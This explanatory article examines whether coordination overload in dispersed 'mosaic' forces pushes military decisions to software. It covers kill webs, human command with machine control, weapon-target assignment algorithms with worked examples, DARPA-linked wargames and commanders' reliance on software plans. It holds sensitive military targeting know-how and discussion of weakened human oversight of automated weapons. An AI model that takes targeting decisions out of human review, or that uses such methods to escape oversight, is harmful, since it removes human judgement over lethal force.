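# Coordination overload as a driver of automated military decision-making

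## What is the claim that coordination overload shifts decisions to machines?

Coordination overload occurs when a military force needs more pairings, timings and reassignments than its people can work out in the time available. Some military analysts argue that a force of many small, dispersed platforms (vehicles, vessels, aircraft, launchers or satellites that carry sensors, weapons or communications) will reach that state in a war against a strong opponent. They argue that decisions will then pass to software, even where nobody chose to give up command. The worry is older than today's artificial intelligence. Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* appeared in the US Army War College's journal in 2001.

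When an enemy vessel appears, a naval commander with three destroyers mostly has to decide which one should deal with it, and a short radio exchange can settle that. Each ship has its own radar, missiles and a captain who can order them to fire. The same commander might instead have a frigate and sixty small uncrewed craft: twenty with sensors, twenty that act as decoys and twenty with launchers. If any sensor can guide any launcher, a single target allows 400 sensor-launcher pairings, not counting the choices of where to place decoys and when to fire. The options also change whenever a craft runs low on fuel, drops off the network or sinks.

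The figure of sixty is an illustration, but the swap is a real proposal. In *Mosaic Warfare*, a study sponsored by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), Clark, Patt and Schramm (2020) suggest replacing a group of three destroyers with a frigate and several uncrewed surface vessels. They accept that commanders and their staffs would have difficulty managing so many more elements if they were directed in the same way, so they propose automated control.

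### Kill chains, kill webs and mosaics

A kill chain is the sequence of sensing a target, deciding to attack it, and striking it. A destroyer carries everything needed for a whole kill chain. Clark and colleagues describe a gradual move toward spreading the chain across separate systems. Engineers can link these systems in a fixed order, so that one unit's sensor guides another unit's missile. A kill web is a more flexible set of sensors, decision points and weapons that can form many alternative kill chains, and planners choose among them before the mission. In mosaic warfare, a DARPA concept, commanders combine and recombine many simple platforms during the operation, so a drone may serve first as a sensor and later as a decoy or a radio relay.

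The name "mosaic warfare" comes from a contrast that Thomas Burns, a former DARPA office director, drew for Magnuson in *DARPA Tiles Together a Vision of Mosaic Warfare*. Burns compared today's weapons to jigsaw pieces, each of which fits one place in one picture, and wanted something closer to tiles. In his simple example from land warfare, a ground robot ahead of the main force spots an enemy tank and passes the coordinates back, and a launcher in the rear fires. Burns said this should be possible but was not, because the interfaces could not carry that kind of information.

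Militaries already assemble forces for particular tasks, and War on the Rocks notes that the US Marine Corps does so routinely. The speed and complexity of the recombination are new. Advocates want that complexity for its effect on the enemy. The Hudson Institute describes the aim as widening one's own options while confronting the opponent with dilemmas it may be unable to solve. The argument about overload depends on whether the same complexity also overwhelms the side that creates it.

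### Command and control

Command means deciding what a force should achieve and at what risk, and answering for the result. Control means directing and adjusting forces so that they carry out what command has decided. Not everyone separates the two. Black, Lucas and colleagues (2024), in *Command and Control in the Future*, a paper for the UK Ministry of Defence, report that the combined term has no straightforward definition. Hinote (2024), in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams*, deliberately uses "command" for both. (Hinote is a retired US Air Force lieutenant general.)

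The separation matters a good deal here, because the mosaic proposal rests on it. Clark and colleagues call their scheme human command and machine control, and they describe how it would run:

1. The commander forms an approach to the operation, enters the tasks into a computer and adds an estimate of the enemy's size and effectiveness.
2. A machine controller (software that turns a commander's task orders into plans and assignments) lists the forces that are in contact. The commander chooses which of them to make available.
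3. The controller queries those units, and they reply with their position, condition and relevant capabilities, in a kind of bidding that the authors liken to a ride-sharing app.
4. The controller simulates ways of doing the job and proposes one or more courses of action, meaning plans that assign forces, tactics and timing to the tasks.
5. The commander accepts a plan, or changes the task orders and runs the software again.

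The commander formally remains in charge but chooses from options that software generated, and each rerun gives up some of the speed that justified the software. Clark and colleagues also observe that the need to review plans naturally limits how many tasks one commander can manage. So in their design, automation moves the human bottleneck from working out the plan to judging it.

### The argument in five links

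Advocates and worried observers rarely set out the whole argument in one place. Pieced together, it has five steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Dispersed forces multiply the possible combinations. Dan Patt, who helped coin the term mosaic warfare, speaks in Magnuson's article of "thousands upon thousands of connections" once every sensor can reach every decision-maker and every weapon. Mathematics can test this. The useful count is the number of combinations left after range, fuel and weapon type have ruled out the hopeless ones.
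2. Combat leaves little time. Common Dreams' *Robot Generals* (2020) sums up the expectation among US strategists that battles which once took days or weeks could take hours, or even minutes. Timing data from real fights and exercises would test it, provided that analysts keep different decisions apart: a crew under missile attack may have seconds, while a staff planning a landing may have days.
3. People cannot work through the combinations in that time. Hinote holds that machines can optimise across hundreds of variables where people can only settle for something adequate. The relevant evidence is experimental. Researchers would give the same operators more and more platforms, record where performance drops, and then see whether extra staff or more delegation restores it.
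4. Software can. Clark and colleagues write that a machine controller, unlike a human staff, could assess the combinations exhaustively. That is a strong claim, since a number that grows fast enough to defeat a staff may defeat an exhaustive search as well. In practice the software needs only to find a good plan soon enough, and field trials against jamming, decoys and a clever opponent would show whether it does.
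5. People therefore keep formal authority while software shapes or makes the decisions. To test this, investigators would need records of how often commanders reject or alter a proposal, how long they look at it, and whether they could have recognised a bad one. Accident inquiries sometimes contain such records.

The evidence for some links in this claim is thinner than the literature suggests. Hinote concedes that no test range can reproduce a wave of hypersonic weapons or the full electronic clutter of a major war, so some algorithms will run live for the first time in battle. In wargames run by Clark and colleagues, players standing in for commanders tended to accept the software's plans without much question, though the researchers attribute this to how simplified the game was. Black and colleagues warn that nobody has robust measures of how well decisions work in complex conditions.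 It is therefore hard to say whether war is becoming more complex, as the claim assumes, or whether its complexity is only changing form.

The last link also does not follow from the other four by logic alone. A force at the limit of what its people can coordinate could slow down, spread the work over more officers, or rule out most combinations in advance, and critics expect militaries to do something like this. Nobody in the scenario decides to hand over command, but the growth in combinations is itself a design choice, since somebody ordered the sixty craft.

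### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military automation usually describe humans as in, on or out of a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the system cannot attack until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a supervising person stops it. With humans out of the loop, the system selects and attacks targets after activation, and no person is in a position to intervene. The American Security Project gives Project Maven, whose software searches drone imagery for targets and passes them to people who decide, as an example of a human in the loop. Its example of a human on the loop is Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, in autonomous mode.

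The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*, 2023). This includes supervised weapons that an operator can override, so the term covers both "on" and "out of" the loop. But Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, complains that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

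The labels are now a matter of policy. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine on how US forces choose targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg News story published by NDTV. The doctrine foresees a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. It adds that future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The reasons given in the passage Bloomberg quotes are the speed of war and rivals' progress in AI. These support the part of the argument about time, but they are not evidence that the number of combinations drives the change.

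### Three different things that software might do

Much of the disagreement comes from treating three kinds of automation as one.

Once a person has set the goal and the available forces, software can calculate assignments, such as which aircraft should meet which tanker or which launcher is close enough to which target. Overload is a very good reason to automate this task, because it is a large matching problem under time pressure and people can often check the answer. Hinote notes that an experienced planner of air refuelling can quickly see whether the program is matching aircraft to tankers properly.

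Software can also propose plans, including tactics, timing and the division of effort among tasks, and these are harder to check. Clark and colleagues see an advantage in this because a machine controller may suggest plans that a human staff would not normally consider and the enemy would not expect. But the commander also has less experience with which to judge such plans. Overload is a fair reason to want this help, but how much of the real decision shifts to the software depends on what the commander can still see, question and change.

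Finally, software can decide to attack. The argument from overload is weakest here, because judging whether a particular vessel is hostile, and whether sinking it is worth the risk to a nearby ferry, does not involve sorting through combinations. Adding launchers does not make these judgements harder, though it can make them come faster. The argument therefore needs the further premise that no time remains for a human to judge each target. That is plausible for a ship under a salvo of missiles, but much less plausible for an attack that a staff has planned since the morning. US policy already makes some allowance for the missile case. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) exempts supervised weapons that defend crewed ships and bases against saturation attacks from the senior review that other autonomous weapons need, provided they strike objects, not people.

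Hinote offers, as hypotheses, a division of decisions between humans and machines. Humans would make the general decision to use lethal force, including the limits of place, time and target. Humans and machines would share the choice of tactics. Machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto. These levels are easy to confuse. Humans would decide whether to use lethal force in general, but a machine would make the initial decision about any particular target, and a person would have to object in time to stop it.

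### Other reasons to automate

Overload is one of several motives for automating military decisions, and lost communications are another. If jamming cuts the link to a drone, the drone must either continue by itself or give up, regardless of how many drones the force has. Clark and colleagues expect an enemy to contest communications throughout a war, and they would have commanders control only the forces they can reach. Hinote wants senior commanders to send trained algorithms to their subordinates at the outset, so that a unit that loses contact still has a detailed version of the commanders' intent. A perfect radio network would remove this reason for automation, but it would not reduce overload and might worsen it by putting more platforms within one commander's reach.

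The shortage and cost of people are another reason to automate. Clark, Patt and Schramm (2019) argued that US personnel costs were rising much faster than inflation. A navy that cannot crew its ships has a reason to automate even a single vessel on a quiet patrol, where there is plenty of time for each decision. This motive overlaps with overload when junior officers are cut off from headquarters. They have no planning staff, as Clark, Patt and Schramm noted in their longer 2020 study, so they may be overloaded by a number of platforms that a full headquarters could handle. In this case a lack of people causes the overload, and more staff could in principle fix it.

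The motives are easy to confuse because they lead to the same purchases. An autonomous drone that keeps flying under jamming is weak evidence that its commander was overloaded, and the same is true of whole organisations. In October 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and by early December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for it (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A military that feared jamming, or could not find enough sailors, might build such a command even if its officers could coordinate every platform they had.

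## How fast does the coordination problem grow as platforms are added?

As platforms are added, the number of kill chains available against a single target grows quickly, but the number of complete plans for sharing weapons among many targets grows far faster.

If every part of a force can connect to every other part, the number of kill chains is the number of sensors times the number of decision points times the number of weapons. Three ships that each use only their own radar, captain and missiles have 3 chains, but they would have 27 if they could share everything. A force with 10 sensors, 4 decision points and 12 weapons has 480. Adding one weapon adds 40 chains, and doubling the number of sensors, decision points and weapons multiplies the total by eight, to 3,840. A computer can list that many immediately, and a commander with one target can usually rule out most of them by range alone.

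A plan for a whole engagement has to give every weapon a target. If each of 12 different weapons can engage any of 8 targets, there are 8¹² possible plans, or about 68.7 billion. A person who considered one plan per second would need almost 2,200 years to check them all. A computer that checked a billion per second would need 69 seconds, but each extra weapon multiplies the work by eight, so with 20 weapons the same computer would need more than 36 years. If each of the 12 weapons can also fire in either of two time slots, the number of plans rises to about 281 trillion.

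These totals overstate the number of useful choices. If each weapon can reach only 3 of the 8 targets, 12 weapons allow 531,441 plans. If all 12 weapons are identical and can reach every target, only the number sent to each target matters, and the total falls to 50,388. The number of plans therefore depends on the variety of a force as well as its size. Advocates of dispersed forces want that variety. *Gaining Decision-Making Advantage through Force Design and Mission Integration*, a set of Hudson Institute slides by Walton, presents "heterogeneity at scale" as a benefit because it lets commanders tailor their forces.

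### The weapon-target assignment problem

Mathematicians have studied this kind of planning since the 1950s as the weapon-target assignment problem. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, define it as choosing the assignment that minimises the expected value of the targets that survive:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_{j} V_j \prod_{i} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

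Here $V_j$ is the value of target $j$, $p_{ij}$ is the probability that one weapon of type $i$ destroys it, and $x_{ij}$ is the number of weapons of that type sent against it. The $x_{ij}$ must be whole numbers, and no plan may use more weapons of any type than the force has.

The problem is awkward because a target's chances of surviving each shot multiply. Suppose a target is worth 10 and each shot has an even chance of destroying it. The first shot removes an expected 5 points of value, the second 2.5 and the third 1.25. A planner therefore cannot tell what a weapon is worth against that target without knowing which other weapons will be fired at it.

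In 1986 Lloyd and Witsenhausen proved that the yes-or-no version of the problem, which asks whether any plan keeps the expected surviving value below a given figure, is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed plan quickly with the formula. But nobody knows a method that will always find such a plan, if one exists, in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square or cube. A method of that kind would also solve every other problem in the class NP, which includes many scheduling and routing problems. Most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists, though nobody has proved that it doesn't.

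This result concerns exact answers in the worst cases. A typical engagement may still be easy to plan, and a nearly perfect plan may be easy to find even when the perfect one is not. Engineers therefore turned to heuristics, which are shortcuts that tend to produce good plans without guaranteeing the best one. *Algorithm Suite for SDI MidCourse Weapons Allocation* (1987), written for the American missile-defence programme, gives NP-completeness as the reason for using them.

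In a simpler version of the problem, each weapon gets one target and each target gets one weapon, so no shot depends on another. Norkin (2026), in *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection*, shows that the formula then becomes linear, so a plan's value is the sum of the values of its pairs. With 12 weapons and 12 targets there are still about 479 million possible plans, but the Hungarian method, an exact procedure from the 1950s, finds the best one without listing them all. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025) reports that the method's workload grows with the cube of the number of weapons or targets, so doubling both means roughly eight times the work. A huge number of combinations therefore does not make a problem hard by itself, and an argument for overload based only on that number is incomplete.

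### Three weapons and three targets

A small one-to-one example shows why coordination is worth the trouble. The numbers are the expected value that each weapon would destroy.

| Weapon | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 9 | 8 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 |

A hurried planner might take the highest-scoring remaining pair each time. That sends A to target 1 for 9 points, then C to target 3 for 5, and leaves B with target 2 for 3, a total of 17. The best plan sends A to target 2, B to target 1 and C to target 3, for a total of 21, because A loses one point by switching targets with B, while B gains five.

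Computer scientists call the hurried rule greedy. Each greedy choice rules out at most two of the pairs in the best plan, and neither can be worth more than the choice itself, so when no payoff is negative, the greedy total is at least half the best possible. For the full problem, Ahuja and colleagues describe a similar rule, which is to always send the next weapon wherever it improves the plan most. If all the weapons are identical, this rule gives the best plan.

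### How an auction finds the best plan

Clark and colleagues' proposed machine controller collects something like bids from its units. Auction algorithms give that idea an exact form. Bertsekas (2023), in *New Auction Algorithms for the Assignment Problem and Extensions*, describes a family of them that he first proposed in 1979. For the table above, a basic version works as follows:

1. Every target starts with a price of zero, and no weapon has a target. The prices are only bookkeeping.
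2. The software picks a weapon without a target and subtracts each target's current price from that weapon's payoff.
3. It enters a bid for the target with the highest result. The bid raises that target's price by the gap between the weapon's best and second-best results, plus a small increment, here 0.25.
4. The weapon takes the target. Any weapon that held it before loses it and has to bid again.
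5. The software repeats steps 2 to 4 until every weapon has a target.

If C happens to bid first, the auction takes four bids.

| Bidder | Payoff minus price on targets 1, 2 and 3 | Takes | New price |
|---|---|---|---:|
| C | 4, 3, 5 | Target 3 | 1.25 |
| A | 9, 8, −0.25 | Target 1 | 1.25 |
| B | 6.75, 3, 0.75 | Target 1, from A | 5.25 |
| A | 3.75, 8, −0.25 | Target 2 | 4.50 |

The result is the 21-point plan. Each weapon is assigned a target within 0.25 of the best it could get at the final prices, so the plan's total is within 0.75 of the best possible. Because all the payoffs are whole numbers, a shortfall of less than 1 must be zero, and the plan is therefore optimal.

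The small increment prevents endless loops. Bertsekas gives an example in which three bidders value two objects equally and the third object at nothing. Without the increment, two of the bidders keep taking the same object from each other and its price never changes. With it, prices rise until one bidder accepts the worthless object. This can take many bids, about 400 if the two good objects are worth 100 each and the increment is 0.25. Bertsekas discusses larger initial increments and cooperation among bidders as ways to shorten the process.

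Auctions suit dispersed forces because a unit can calculate its bid from its own payoffs and the current prices. The Hungarian method needs the whole payoff table, either in one place or copied to every unit. But the basic auction fails when several weapons can attack one target, because the value of each bid then depends on which other bids succeed.

Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Marginal Return*, propose a way to avoid this. Each unit calculates how much the overall plan would improve if it reassigned one of its own weapons, and sends a ranked list of these changes to the others. Every unit merges the lists and accepts the best change. It then deletes any other change that involves the same weapon or the same targets, and continues down the list. The researchers prove that the total improvement equals the sum of the gains from the accepted changes, because a target's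 survival depends only on the weapons aimed at it.

In simulations with two to five targets and at most nine weapons, small enough to check every plan, the median result after one or two rounds of messages was nearly identical to the optimum. In larger cases, with up to 150 weapons, the method was compared only with two rival methods. The number of rounds matters because radio messages take time and can reveal a unit's position. Each round also requires the lists from all participating units, so one jammed unit could hold up the rest unless designers add a rule for leaving it out.

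### Dividing the work among cells

People have long shrunk the problem by dividing it. Suppose a commander splits the 12 weapons and 8 targets into four cells, each with 3 weapons and 2 targets. Each cell has 2³ = 8 possible plans, so the four officers in charge consider 32 plans between them. Working in parallel at ten seconds per plan, they would finish in 80 seconds.

Separating weapons and targets into cells rules out pairings across cells, leaving only 24 of the 96 possible weapon-target pairs. If one cell faces an especially dangerous target while another faces only decoys, the weapons best suited to that target may be in the wrong cell.

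The points lost by dividing the battle into cells depend on where the commander draws the boundaries. In the three-weapon example, putting A and target 1 in one cell and everything else in another gives at best 17 points, no better than the greedy plan. Putting A and B with targets 1 and 2, and C with target 3, gives the full 21. The second division works because it keeps together the weapons that compete for the same targets. Such divisions often follow from geography, since a launcher usually cannot reach the far side of the battle.

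A higher headquarters can also keep a smaller problem for itself, such as moving a few weapons between cells. Day (1966), in *Allocating Weapons to Target Complexes by Means of Nonlinear Programming*, divided the problem this way, into several targeting problems "in the small" and one "in the large". The best division may be hard to find. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1986), in *Intractable Problems in Control Theory*, proved that a well-known problem in decentralised decision-making is NP-complete. In practice the cells only need a division that works well enough, and officers can often prepare one before the fighting starts.

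### How close fast solvers come

Ahuja and colleagues wrote in 2003 that earlier exact methods could not handle even 20 weapons and 20 targets. Their own exact method solved a case with 80 of each, but took more than 16 hours. Their heuristic starts with a good plan and then searches for chains of swaps that improve it, in which several weapons change targets at once. Getting from 17 to 21 in the small example takes a swap like this, because A and B have to exchange targets. On a problem with 80 weapons and 80 targets, the heuristic came within 0.0003% of the optimum in under a fifth of a second. With 200 of each, it took about a second. The researchers concluded that the problem was now "well-solved".

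Exact methods have since improved greatly. *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut* (Bertsimas and Paskov, 2025) reports exact solutions in seconds to problems that used to take hours, and a method that scales to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 targets on a laptop. But O'Neil (2024), the chief technology officer of a software company, recalls replying "probably not" when a potential customer wondered whether one optimisation technique could allocate millions of drones in real time during combat.

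Some shortcuts do worse. In *Computational Efficiency vs. Optimality in Weapon-Target Assignment*, published by a Chilean naval journal, a fast heuristic gave a solution 9.7% worse than that of the exact method, which took 137 times as long. The tiny gaps that Ahuja and colleagues found also may not carry over to a real force, where many weapons would have almost no chance of destroying many of the targets. Because real data are classified, they used random numbers and gave every weapon a 60% to 90% chance against every target.

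Clark and colleagues expect that a machine controller could assess every combination, and Walton's slides also require this. No computer can assess them all by listing plans once a force has more than a few dozen varied weapons. An exact solver can still prove that a plan is the best, because it rejects plans in bulk. For example, if it calculates that no plan sending the first weapon to target 4 can beat a plan it already has, it can discard 8.6 billion of the 68.7 billion plans at once. Whether this is fast enough depends on the case, and heuristics can't prove that a plan is the best.

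### When the inputs are wrong

All these results measure how well a solver handles the numbers it receives, which may be wrong. Suppose an undetected jammer means that A would destroy only 2 points of value at target 2, not 8. That one wrong entry in the table reduces the "best" plan's yield from 21 points to 15, below the 17 that the greedy plan still yields because it sends A elsewhere.

Researchers have two main ways to allow for uncertainty. A stochastic method gives each possibility a probability and looks for the best average result. Norkin does this for air defence, weighting several possible enemy attack plans by likelihood. A robust method prepares for the worst case within some range. Norkin reports that Bertsimas and Paskov consider both approaches for very large problems.

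Stochastic and robust methods can choose different plans. If there is a 30% chance of the jammer, the original plan averages 19.2 points and the greedy plan 17, so a stochastic method keeps the original. A robust method compares their worst-case scores, 15 and 17, and switches to the greedy plan. Both choices are mathematically valid but reflect different attitudes to risk, and deciding how much risk to accept is part of command.

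Someone also has to estimate the probabilities, and an enemy who can guess those estimates has a reason to do whatever the defender thought unlikely. The basic formula further assumes that shots succeed or fail independently. If two shots each have a 50% chance of destroying a target, its chance of survival is 25% if the shots are independent, but 50% if the same decoy would fool both missiles.

Much of this work also treats the problem as static, meaning that the solver is given all the weapons and targets at the start and every weapon fires in a single stage. In the dynamic version, commanders fire some weapons, see what happened and then assign the rest. The dynamic version is closer to the constant recombination of mosaic warfare. Ahuja and colleagues suggest building on their methods to solve it, while Mammadov and colleagues leave it to future work.

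### How much of this people would have to do

Staffs do not plan by comparing all 68.7 billion possible plans, and none could. An officer who applies the greedy rule to 12 weapons and 8 targets works from a table of 96 payoffs, and an officer in charge of one of the four cells needs only six. No theorem shows that the resulting plans would be too poor to win with. Whether they are good enough depends on the enemy and the time available, and the limits of human supervision have to be found by experiment.

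Keeping the table up to date may be the more serious burden. Suppose each of the 12 weapons moves, burns fuel or loses contact enough to change its payoffs once every two minutes. Someone then has to revise a row of eight payoffs every ten seconds on average. With 60 weapons, it would be every two seconds. This workload grows only in proportion to the number of weapons, much more slowly than the number of plans, but it could overwhelm people even with a modest number of weapons.

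Every solver described here takes the target values, $V_j$, as given, so none of this requires software to choose the goals. If a commander rules out a target, the software can plan without it.

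## Does a force built to confuse the enemy also overload its own commanders?

Complexity imposition means making one's own force hard for the enemy to read by multiplying the ways it could act. Clark and colleagues advocate the idea and rely on their machine controller to keep the complexity from overwhelming friendly commanders too. They tested this combination in three wargames, with encouraging results. But no human staff in those games tried to run a mosaic force without the software, so the games could not show how overloaded commanders would be without it.

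### Complexity as a weapon

The idea draws on John Boyd, a military theorist who described decision-making as a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Orienting means working out what the other side is doing and why, and Boyd wanted to disrupt that step. Clark and colleagues add the practical argument that military and commercial sensors are spreading so widely that nobody will be able to prevent observation. An enemy that can see sixty small craft may still not know which ones matter or what they are about to do.

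Their main historical example is the Second World War. German fighters and submarines often failed to find or reach their targets because the Allies deceived, confused and suppressed them, even though Germany's losses in these battles were too light to stop its operations. This is good evidence that confusing an enemy can work, but the Allies did it with tools such as radar, radar-obscuring chaff and codebreaking, not with units that recombined during a battle.

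Complexity might hurt the enemy more than the side that creates it, because a commander needs only one good plan while the enemy has to prepare for every plausible one. If a force has 480 possible kill chains against a target, its commander can use the first one that works. But if he always uses the obvious one, the enemy will learn to ignore the other 479. In follow-up work on mosaic warfare, the Hudson Institute warns that a dispersed force becomes only marginally more complex if its staff keep to the few ways of fighting that give each operation the best odds. To stay unpredictable, commanders have to use unfamiliar combinations, which take the most work to plan and judge.

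Clark and colleagues therefore pair imposing complexity on the enemy with human command and machine control, in which people contribute flexibility and creative insight and machines contribute speed and scale. They are particularly concerned about junior officers cut off from headquarters planners. Mission command, the practice of giving subordinates a goal and letting them choose how to reach it, already provides for this situation, but the researchers expect these officers to fall back on habitual tactics that an enemy can predict. The software is supposed to reduce the officers' workload and make their tactics harder to predict.

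### One order through the machine controller

In the version of the machine controller that Clark and colleagues used in their games, a task order specified the task's nature, context, priority, timing and location, and how much risk the commander would accept. A commander who wants to disable a coastal radar before a convoy passes at dawn might specify that the radar must be out of action by 5 a.m., that the task ranks second after protecting the convoy, and that the force may lose uncrewed boats but not crewed ships.

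The controller leaves out units that are too hard to reach or that the task does not need, which keeps the commander's force manageable. Among the units the commander makes available, a nearby boat with a jammer and plenty of fuel makes a much stronger bid for the radar task than a distant launcher does.

The game version assigned units to tasks in order of priority, so protecting the convoy would come first. This method is closer to the greedy rule than to an auction that searches for the best overall plan. If both tasks need the same jammer, the convoy gets it, even if another boat would protect the convoy almost as well.

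The controller then offers three courses of action, each covering all the tasks the commander has ordered for that turn. One might use decoys and a missile from a frigate, another a jammer and several small drones, and the third a submarine. In the games, each plan also had a "figure of merit", a single number that combined the force's effectiveness against the enemy with how well the plan met the commander's criteria.

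After the commander picks a plan, human staff send out the orders, though Clark and colleagues expect the controller to do this itself eventually. Units that lose contact with one another use their own sensors and predictive models to estimate where the others are and what they are doing. Units report back when they finish, when they cannot finish, or when something happens that the commander asked to hear about, such as an unexpected enemy ship arriving.

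Units may move, drop off the network or sink while the commander chooses forces and compares the three plans. Clark and colleagues acknowledge this problem but think the delay would be much shorter than in traditional planning.

### How the wargames worked

Clark and colleagues ran the games at the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington research institute. All three took place in about 2035:

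- In the first, a US-led task force evacuated civilians from the Democratic Republic of Congo and helped its government resist forces that were trying to overthrow it.
- In the second, the task force confronted a regional power that was attacking US allies. It also had to rescue hostages, protect oil and gas facilities, and recover nuclear material.
- In the third and hardest, it had to weaken a network of radars, air defences, aircraft and missiles in Tanzania and Kenya, during a wider war across the Indian Ocean.

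A traditional team and a mosaic team each played these scenarios with forces of roughly equal total capability. The traditional team used a force based on current Pentagon plans and planned by hand. The mosaic team had a command cell that set the strategy and three planning cells, each with a third of the mosaic units and its own access to the simplified controller.

Each turn covered two to six hours of fighting, and the teams could take as long as they liked to plan it. Referees worked out the results using a model with no random element, so that the researchers could replay turns later with different choices. The enemy followed a script, which the referees could change in response to the players' actions.

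The researchers assumed that engineers had already solved the problems of logistics, communications, the machine controller and autonomous vehicles. The games included enemy jamming, but every mosaic unit could exchange data with the others, and at least one could periodically receive the commander's orders. Small craft were expendable once deployed. Because the scenarios lasted less than a month and covered no more than 300 nautical miles, they judged that larger units could mostly carry their own supplies.

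The researchers say openly that they were asking whether the concept would be useful if the technology worked, which is a reasonable question. But their assumptions also removed work that commanders would otherwise have to do. A staff is more likely to be overloaded if it has to find fuel for sixty boats or get orders to a unit whose radio uses the wrong data format.

### What the games found

The researchers scored each group of units for complexity by taking the natural logarithm of the number of kill chains it could form. A group with 480 chains scores 6.2, and one with 3,840 scores 8.3. Each extra point means about 2.7 times as many chains. In the third game, at least three-quarters of the mosaic groups outscored at least three-quarters of the traditional ones.

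This result mostly confirms that the researchers built the force they intended, since units that can combine in more ways will form more chains. It does not show that the enemy was confused, and Clark and colleagues say the games did not determine whether complexity made enemy decisions worse. The enemy followed a script, so there was no enemy commander to confuse. Referees did change the enemy's plans after some mosaic moves, but not necessarily because of the complexity. The score also counts the possibilities that friendly planners have to sort through, so a high score could just as well indicate a heavy workload for them.

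The mosaic team carried out more actions at the same time in the second and third games, but it also had more people because the researchers wanted as many participants as possible to try the new system. They acknowledge that the extra players may have let the mosaic team consider more tasks, and that the smaller traditional team may have had the advantage of reaching agreement more easily. Since they did not run the games with equal numbers, it is unclear how much either effect mattered.

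In the third game the gap in simultaneous actions narrowed, mainly because returning players on the traditional team began to trust subordinate units to work out their own tactics, which gave the players more time for the overall plan. This suggests that some of the mosaic team's advantage came from delegation, which does not require software. But the improvement also rested on the assumption that subordinate units could do this tactical work. Clark and colleagues don't mention anyone playing those units, so the game may have left the work out.

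As losses mounted, tactics became more important and the traditional team slowed again. It spent so long planning its fifth turn that it had no time for a sixth.

The mosaic cells also planned faster than the traditional team, and their planning times varied less. Players described the controller's proposals as "85 percent solutions" that they only had to adjust, while the traditional team had to assign forces and design tactics from scratch. Clark and colleagues suggest that better modelling tools might have helped the traditional team, although it would still have had to build its plans by hand. Each mosaic cell also had to plan for only a third of the mosaic units.

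Only the mosaic team achieved its objective in the third game, and it did so in two of the three phases. It started with many risky attacks, then concentrated on the main missile sites, and then spread out again. It lost more units than the traditional team, but they cost less than a third as much. This suggests that having many cheap units gives commanders useful freedom to take risks. But the mosaic team had different forces, different software and more planners, so we cannot tell from this result which difference mattered most.

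### How players treated the software's plans

Clark and colleagues give two rather different accounts of how players responded to the controller. In one, players accepted its plans with little question because the game was so simplified. In the other, players often questioned plans that used unfamiliar groups of units or unconventional tactics. They wanted to know which radio links a plan depended on, how the force would move and fight, and why it included a particular unit. The controller could not provide this detail.

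Both accounts could be true if players accepted most plans quickly and questioned only the strange ones. But strange plans are the most likely to surprise an enemy, so commanders may take longest to review the plans that matter most for complexity imposition.

A commander who rejected all three plans could not write another, but could change the task order and run the software again. The researchers chose this rule to stop players from returning to predictable tactics, but it means that accepting a plan is not clear evidence of trust. A player might accept a mediocre plan because another run seemed unlikely to produce a better one.

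Players had some influence over the results because they could change the priorities, the estimate of enemy strength, the amount of surveillance, and the preference for crewed or uncrewed units. Seeing how the plans changed helped them understand how the controller worked. They also relied on the figure of merit to compare plans, although Clark and colleagues say it was not a true measure of a force's capability. A single number makes a commander's job easier only because it hides the trade-offs the commander is supposed to judge.

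The lack of explanations may also have made the mosaic team look faster than it would be in practice, since the players would have needed time to read the controller's answers to their questions. Clark and colleagues expect commanders to examine the software's recommendations carefully at first and to accept them more readily as it builds a good record, so some of the promised speed depends on commanders checking less.

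### The cost of keeping options open

The later Hudson Institute study's goal is a lasting "optionality advantage", which means having more options than the enemy. Conventional planners choose the course of action that seems most likely to work, commit to it early and send the remaining forces elsewhere. Under the Hudson approach, they would wait until the last possible moment to make choices that close off other options.

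This could be very useful against an enemy that adapts, but it adds to the coordination problem. If a commander keeps three plans open instead of one, someone or something has to keep all three up to date as units move and burn fuel. The Hudson study acknowledges that the staffs of America's regional commanders lack the organisation and processes to combine forces in many different ways for imminent missions. It proposes a tool that would take a proposed course of action and find the particular units to carry it out, rather as a compiler turns a programmer's instructions into code a computer can run.

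The study also warns that an enemy could mislead planning software that learns without supervision. For example, an enemy might repeatedly let a weak type of attack succeed, so that the software recommends that attack when it matters. Someone on the friendly side would have to watch for such tricks. The wargames could not test this burden, because their enemy followed a script and nobody was trying to deceive the controller.

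### Colonel Blotto and free choices

RAND, an American research organisation, studied mosaic warfare with a mathematical game called Colonel Blotto. *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) describes the game as two players simultaneously dividing limited resources among several contests. In the simplest version, whoever sends more to a contest wins it.

Suppose there are three battlefields. One side has two large ships, each with a strength of three, and the other has six boats, each with a strength of one. The total strengths are equal, but there are only 6 ways to distribute the ships and 28 to distribute the boats. The boats' commander sends four to one battlefield and one to each of the others. If the enemy keeps its ships together, the boats win two battlefields. If it separates them without knowing where the four boats are, the boats still win two battlefields in two cases out of three.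 But if it knows where the four boats are, it can avoid them and win the other two battlefields. The boats' advantage therefore depends on the enemy not knowing where they are.

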